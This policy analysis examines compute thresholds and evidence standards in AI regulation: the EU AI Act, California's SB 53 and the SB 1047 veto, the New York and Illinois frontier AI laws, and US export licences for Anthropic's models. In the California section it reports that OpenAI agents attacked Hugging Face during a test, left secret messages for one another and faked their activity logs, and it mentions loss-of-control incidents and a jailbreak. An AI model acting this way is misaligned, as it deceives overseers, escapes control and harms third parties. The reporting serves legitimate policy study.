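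The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which as adopted in 2024 lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This could resemble the loss of a licence to release a model. But the AI Act lets a model stay on the market until the Commission acts, whereas a licensing regime would keep it off the market until the regulator approved it.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, although Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports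 that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information".

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests for information after their models attacked other companies during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A licensing authority could act on that view by refusing permission, but the AI Office has to gather documents, and perhaps run an evaluation, before it can demand changes.

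### Above the line, the provider must prove its case

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Article 52 requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, so the provider carries the burden of proof.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers who argue that a model presents no systemic risk must show this from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer with an extremely capable model would probably lose that argument even if its security were excellent.

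A rebuttal is harder because Article 52 has the provider present its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out this difficulty and suggest that a provider with no model to test could compare its planned design with existing models. Such a comparison is weak evidence, particularly for a new design. Article 52 does not mention a second attempt after testing, because its reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated itself.

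### Below the line, the Commission must

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. The first four, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, duration or energy use of training) and the kinds of input and output. The Act's explanatory text, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

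This gives the Commission a way to deal with distillation. If a developer spent 10^24 FLOP copying most of the abilities of a frontier model, the copy would be well below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. It would need evidence that the copy was comparable to the most advanced models, but not that it had hurt anyone. Most of the criteria measure size or reach.

A provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider whose model was borderline when it was designated may have few new reasons to give.

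A scientific panel can help the Commission find such models by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which seems right because an alert only allows the Commission to investigate.

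Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Searches up to December 2026 found no such list, and no published designation or decision on a rebuttal. The Commission may have made decisions confidentially, but without published reasons, developers can't tell how much evidence a successful rebuttal requires, and outsiders can't tell whether the presumption has ever applied to a harmless model.

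### Counting compute and modified models

The July 2025 guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them to guide enforcement, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes the guidelines' criteria as indicative rather than exhaustive. Under one criterion, a smaller or more efficient version of a model still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger version it came from did.

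Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 3 × 10^24. The addition is 37.5% of the original, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, so the second company would have to notify the Commission. A modification that used little compute would fall far short of a third, even if it gave the model a dangerous ability.

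Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the deployed model. They would exclude computation spent on abandoned experiments and on generating most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse that data to train other models. But they acknowledge that the Act counts synthetic data generation, so a model that exceeds the threshold under the Act could fall below it by their count.

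Their rule for combined models leaves another gap. If a developer builds one model out of several existing ones, the rule would by default count only the compute of the largest. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24, not 9 × 10^25. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but say they had seen no evidence that the practice would become common.

They propose checking a provider's figure by asking for two estimates, one based on parameters and training tokens and the other on the chips, their running time and the share of peak speed they achieved (typically 20% to 60% for language models). Even an honest provider's estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so one could be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and the other 1.2 × 10^25, above it. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, so smaller under-reporting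 might go unnoticed.

Independent checks would be difficult. Cloud companies hold much of the necessary data, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the study found it unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand the data.

### A recommendation to raise the threshold

The study addressed five questions: which models the threshold should capture, when to update it, when providers should notify, how to check their reports and how to measure compute. It found that most of the answers depend on a policy choice the Act leaves open: whether to raise the threshold over time to give early warning of new abilities, or lower it to keep covering the old ones.

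Erben and colleagues chose early warning and suggested using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On that view, 10^25 is too low. Their projections of how many models would exceed it between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that the regulator could thoroughly evaluate a manageable number of models.

This is mainly an argument about the regulator's capacity. The authors think that older models above 10^25 "likely do not pose systemic risks", but offer no test results to support this. Their fallback is the Commission's power to designate individual models, which works only if officials know enough about models that providers no longer have to report. Heim is one of the four authors, so the study is not independent of his earlier paper with Koessler.

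They considered three ways to keep the threshold current:

- An automatic rule tied to the largest known run would need no review, but a leading company could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. It would also take no account of better training methods.
- Reviews on fixed dates would allow proper consultation, though developers could time their runs around them.
- A permanent expert body could assess the threshold continuously. It would build up expertise and react faster, at the price of less certainty for developers.

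The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its main text leans towards continuous assessment. The expert body could do both by assessing continuously and reporting every six months. Training compute for the largest models is growing four- to fivefold a year, so it slightly more than doubles in six months, and each review would need to set a threshold that still works after that increase.

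The reviewers would look at how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Like Heim and Koessler, the authors would raise the threshold if evaluations kept finding minimal risk. They would lower it only after other tools had failed, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They also say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which is a good reason to review the threshold often and not to treat 10^26 as settled.

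The study gives its authors' opinion, not the Commission's. As far as the published law shows, the Commission has not followed the advice. Article 51, as consolidated to 27 July 2026 and including that month's amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

### Who reviews the Act, and how often

Article 112 makes the Commission responsible for reviews and sets a separate timetable for each subject. The dates below come from the version before the July 2026 amendments.

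| Subject of the review | When |
|---|---|
| Banned practices and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Every year |
| New headings for Annex III, transparency rules, supervision | By August 2028, then every four years |
| The AI Office's powers and resources | By August 2028 |
| The Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years |
| Enforcement | By August 2031 |

Article 112 does not mention the compute threshold. The European Commission (2025) says in its answers to common questions that it must review Annex III every year but "can" adapt the threshold. The first scheduled review certain to include the threshold is therefore due in 2029, five years after the Act entered into force, though the Commission may act sooner. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year over those five years, it would be about 1,000 times greater by 2029.

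The Commission can ask member states and national authorities for information for its reviews, and it must take account of the views of the European Parliament, the Council and other relevant bodies. The AI Office must also develop an "objective and participative" method for evaluating risk, a duty that covers the banned practices, Annex III and the transparency rules, but again not the threshold.

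For the first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted member states, held a public consultation and analysed databases of AI incidents. Most of the member states that discussed banned practices saw no need for changes, saying there was little concrete data to justify any because enforcement had not begun. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, but marked the idea for further monitoring.

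These are sensible answers to a review held too early, and they resemble a sunrise reviewer's reluctance to act on warnings alone. The report was also slow, appearing in May 2026, about a year after officials met the member states in May and June 2025. A compute threshold reviewed at that pace would rest on opinions formed when the largest training runs were perhaps a quarter of their size at publication.

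### Evidence for lowering the threshold and for raising it

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. Lowering the threshold applies the Act's duties to more models, and raising it applies them to fewer. Article 51 sets the same test for either change. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art", in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

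The Act is more demanding about its list of high-risk uses, as the European Commission explains in its review.

| Rule | To cover more | To cover less |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | The new use poses a risk at least equal to those already listed | The use no longer poses a high risk, and removing it would not reduce overall protection |
| Classification of one model | The Commission finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | The provider shows that the model poses no systemic risk |
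| The 10^25 threshold | The change is necessary to reflect the state of the art | The same |

So the Act does require the Commission to have a reason for lowering the threshold, but that reason concerns technology rather than harm. If new methods let models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP match the best in the world, the Commission could lower the threshold to cover them without showing that they were dangerous. It could also raise the threshold because models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP had fallen behind the frontier, and it would not have to show that those models were safe. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

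The explanatory text goes a little further. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and the AI Office should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no legal duty. The Commission must also hold consultations before it adopts a delegated act (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024). Consultation lets people submit evidence but sets no standard for how strong it must be.

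Using the same loose test to raise or lower the threshold is defensible for a duty to notify, where mistakes are fairly minor and reversible. For a licensing threshold, the same wording would let officials require licences for more training runs merely by showing that the technology had advanced. The tests for Annex III would be a better model. To lower the threshold, the authority would have to show that the newly covered runs were at least as risky as those already covered. To raise it, the authority would have to show that exempting the runs no longer covered would not reduce protection.

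## California, New York and Illinois: collecting evidence before stronger rules

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill partly because he thought it lacked enough evidence. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to disclose information that could help show whether stronger rules are needed. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Like the EU's AI Act, these laws use a compute threshold but do not require developers to get permission before training.

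### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have needed a kill switch and a yearly outside audit of their safety practices. None of these duties required an official's approval, so the bill would not have created a licence.

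Eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom in a letter that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Newsom's own objection, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was narrower. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and that California might have to act before Congress did. But he wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

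Newsom also objected to judging models by their size. He warned, as quoted in The Hill, that "smaller, specialized models may emerge equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed at the largest ones could therefore give the public a false sense of security. According to The Decoder, he also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system would be used in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

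Newsom put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters without saying how much evidence would be enough, which made it hard to know what a better bill would need. Scott Wiener's office denied that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Newsom's point about size is a fair criticism of the bill's trigger, but it is a reason to cover some smaller models too, not evidence that the large ones are safe. Where customers use a model also matters less if the model does its damage before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

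### A broader idea of evidence

Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who took public comments on a draft and published their final report on 17 June 2025. They used case studies to develop principles for "evidence-based" legislation that would balance safety and innovation, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

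In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accepted more kinds of evidence than most sunrise reviewers do. Besides past harm, they counted modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries. They wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders to verify those disclosures. They also advised lawmakers to keep a way of changing both a threshold's value and the quantity it measures.

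Legislators used the report in drafting SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments based partly on it required developers to set capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded one and document what they did in response. The final law keeps part of this by requiring large developers to explain how they define and assess such thresholds, though they choose the thresholds themselves.

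*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" behind this approach. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is an attempt to avoid both problems by making companies produce evidence now for use in later laws. Ziosi and her co-writers are not neutral judges of the law, however. Three of the 13 also worked on the 2025 report, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

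### Who must disclose what

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

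The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the law applies. The definition does not mention failed runs or the compute used to generate training data, either of which could determine whether the law covers a developer near the threshold.

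The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but it doesn't measure risk. A start-up with $1 billion in funding but little revenue could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and still face only the lighter duties.

The law generates five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
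| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |
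| Whistleblower report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | At any time | The Attorney General, a federal authority or people within the company |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

What a transparency report must include depends on the developer's size. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

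"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

### Less than a licence, but useful for deciding on one

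SB 53 is closer to a disclosure rule than a licensing rule. A large developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and no official can refuse permission to train or release. Another California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the state does not set a required level of safety for their models.

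A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, each penalty is at most about 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, even though they also have to report incidents.

Still, the disclosures could strengthen the case for a licence. If large developers repeatedly broke their frameworks and treated the penalties as a business expense, lawmakers would have evidence that disclosure was not enough. The summaries of internal risks might also show that a company knew about a weakness months before an agent escaped through it, and that an official who had seen the same assessment before training might have stopped the run.

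The same records could weaken the case for licensing. If developers followed demanding frameworks for several years, outsiders confirmed it, and the reported incidents were minor and quickly contained, a licence would add less protection, at least against harms that tend to show up first in small incidents.

But the law leaves out some of the data a reviewer would want. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26 FLOP, so the reports cannot show whether models above the threshold cause more incidents than models below it. It has no provision for collecting data on developers' compliance costs. And because nobody reviews developers' plans before training, there is no record of the mistakes an official would have caught.

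### What happened in the first year

The reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His office later said that the law was never intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

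Most of the statute's definition of a critical safety incident plainly did not fit the OpenAI incident. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This clause might apply, because OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this evaluation tested the agents' ability to exploit software. However, the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and officials may have thought it did not.

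OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would address the kind of incident the current definition missed, but the state would get evidence from the monitoring only if developers also had to report what they found.

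California has published little evidence from SB 53 so far. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with anonymised totals, but only from 1 January 2027. A report showing no critical incidents would be hard to interpret after a year in which the public learned of many AI agents acting without authorization. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

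More evidence came from an ordinary investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). News accounts describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition under laws that apply to businesses generally, and mention no claim under SB 53.

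IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. OpenAI told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

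If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most. That would make it risky to read a trend from disclosures, because

incidents disclosed = incidents that happened × share disclosed.

If the public total for a similar period rose from 27 to 54, the number of incidents might have doubled, or it might have stayed at about 80 while the company disclosed two-thirds of them instead of one-third. A regulator can tell which happened only by checking the company's own records.

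The suit also bears on whether existing law is enough. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. If he wins, a judge could impose some of the conditions a licence might contain. But he filed the suit four months after the attack, and a court order against one company would not bind other companies.

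Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, says it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and campaigning on AI safety when he made the claim. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, thinks the bill would have let the state begin work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. They may be right, but the bill never took effect, so no one can observe what it would have done.

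### An annual review of the definitions

SB 53 has a review clause that works much faster than the EU's. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to take five factors into account:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes
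- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them
- how simple it is to decide whether a developer or model is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

These factors would also suit a licensing threshold, especially the one about advance notice. Outsiders can often check revenue, at least where a company publishes its accounts, but compute is harder to check.

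But none of the five factors concerns danger. As under the EU's test, officials could favour raising the compute threshold simply because training runs had grown, even if the models that dropped below it were still dangerous. The legislature seems to have known this, since it wrote in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may be needed.

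The department does not have to assess in its review whether disclosure has reduced harm or whether California needs a stronger rule. Its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the threshold from 2027, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, Wiener said the Attorney General would lose the power to issue regulations and the Department of Technology would report to the legislature instead. This keeps a large decision with elected lawmakers but could leave an outdated threshold in force for years.

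### New York and Illinois

New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. The amended act and Illinois's SB 315 have much the same definitions and thresholds as California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York has a stricter reporting deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

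The similarity makes it cheaper to comply in several states, but if all three laws use the same 10^26 threshold, comparing them will not show whether a different number would work better. The main difference worth studying is that Illinois requires independent audits. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required them annually from 2030, but the final law does not.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue will need a yearly compliance audit from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

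Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For a company that first qualified on 1 December 2028, it would apply from 1 March 2029. Lawmakers voting on a licence in 2027 will have no audits under the Illinois law to read, and Congress may pre-empt the state laws before any audits arrive.

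Illinois's review is also broader than California's. A single state agency must report aggregated information about incidents and recommend updates to the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In California, one agency handles incident totals and another reviews definitions. The Illinois agency could more easily use what it learns from incidents to recommend a different kind of rule.

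### Can evidence chosen by companies be trusted?

The main objection to disclosure laws is that companies choose much of what they disclose. Under SB 53 they decide which risks to test for and how to summarise the results, and they have an interest in appearing careful. Two developers may also use such different tests that nobody can compare their reports. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

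Outside investigations do not solve the problem if the company sets the terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but only weakly support conclusions about whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

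SB 53 is meant to correct for this partly by helping employees report risks. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter.

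These protections cover employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. That may exclude an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect them. Employees may also stay silent despite the law. According to NPR, California accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. Whistleblower reports are also unrepresentative, because people who see nothing wrong have no reason to file one, so they are most useful as leads for an investigator who can demand documents.

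Audits are a more systematic check. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. An auditor who found that a company had skipped a test or ignored an alarm would give lawmakers much better evidence than the company's own summary. But a company could pass an audit by following a weak framework perfectly. To help decide whether training needs a licence, auditors would also have to judge whether the framework was strong enough, and have access to undisclosed incidents and failed safeguards.

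## US export licences applied to AI models

California, New York and Illinois had to pass new laws to get safety reports from AI developers, but the federal government already had a licensing regime it could extend. Export control law lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, require a licence before certain civilian technology goes abroad. The department has applied these licences to AI models twice, first in a general rule with a compute threshold and then in a letter to one company. Both measures made developers seek permission to share a model, but not to train one. The evidence behind the two measures differed greatly.

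### The AI Diffusion Rule

A model's weights are the numerical values that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, unlike those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have expanded the licensing of advanced chips. US companies could still have trained models of any size in the United States without a licence.

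*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (Mince, 2025) describes the licensing requirement as worldwide, with exceptions for companies from allied countries and for open-weight models. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. If a developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another company then published the weights of a more powerful one, the closed model would no longer need an export licence, because a foreign government could download the better model.

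In the earlier cost-benefit rule, the exemption concerns r, the share of the harm that a licence would prevent. Keeping one model away from an adversary prevents little harm if the adversary can get an equally good one elsewhere. The exemption therefore suits an export licence, which is meant to stop technology from spreading. It would work less well for a training licence, because a model can break out of its test environment whether or not a better one is already available.

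The published reasons for the rule concerned who might get the technology. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule aimed to keep weights from "non-trusted actors", set security standards for protecting them, and stop countries of concern from using US chips to train advanced systems. The White House stressed that the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights. In 2024, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, had found too little evidence about the added risks of open weights to justify restricting them. It advised the government to gather more evidence and keep the option of restricting later models.

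Law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls the rule the product of a broad interagency process. The public could comment only after the rule was published. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and comments were due by 15 May. Companies also had until 15 May to start complying with most of its provisions.

By then there was a new president, and in May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. More than a year later, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described the control on weights as still unenforced. The rule therefore provided no evidence about whether licences would have kept weights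 out of the wrong hands or what they would have cost.

### A letter to one company

Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which was meant for governments and selected companies, is particularly good at finding flaws in software. Fable 5 offered much of the same ability to the public, with safeguards against misuse.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. In his letter he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff, because export law can treat giving them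 controlled technology as a "deemed export".

Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply with the letter, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The letter created a licensing requirement for foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The first, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers "emerging and foundational technologies". The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows officials to tell a company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military intelligence service will use its product.

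### The evidence for the order

The order seems to have followed a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had raised a problem with Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the warning to federal officials. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account of the risk. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before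 launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, but outsiders still can't compare the government's evidence with Anthropic's account.

Even the government's main worry is uncertain. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company. Better safeguards would help against a jailbreak, while checking who the customers are would do more against copying. Without written reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether the order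 suited the problem.

### Easing and withdrawal

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong users, and that he had decided safeguards were good enough for some partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Around 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

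The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

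These conditions are too general for another developer to work out from them how to avoid a similar order. It is also unclear how much they added, because Anthropic had already described monitoring meant to detect attacks quickly and shut them down in its statement of 12 June. The department has not published any test that the models failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June.

### What section 4817 asks for

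Congress had set out a fuller process for new technologies. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President must lead a regular interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must draw on public and classified information. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how export controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a period for public comment.

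These are good questions about any extension of a licence. The first and third are about whether a control would work, and the second is about the harm it could do. The table compares the two extensions on these questions, although the Diffusion Rule did not have to be based on section 4817.

| Section 4817 asks for | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study by several agencies | Yes, according to Gibson Dunn | No |
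| Attention to development abroad | Partly, by exempting models weaker than the best open-weight one | No published comparison |
| Attention to effects on US development | Partly, through its exceptions | No published estimate |
| Attention to whether controls limit spread | Partly, through the same exemption and security standards | No published assessment |
| Public comment | Yes, but after publication | No |

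Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau does not need their formal approval to tell a company that it must apply for one. Kessler would not confirm or deny Jassy's role, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.

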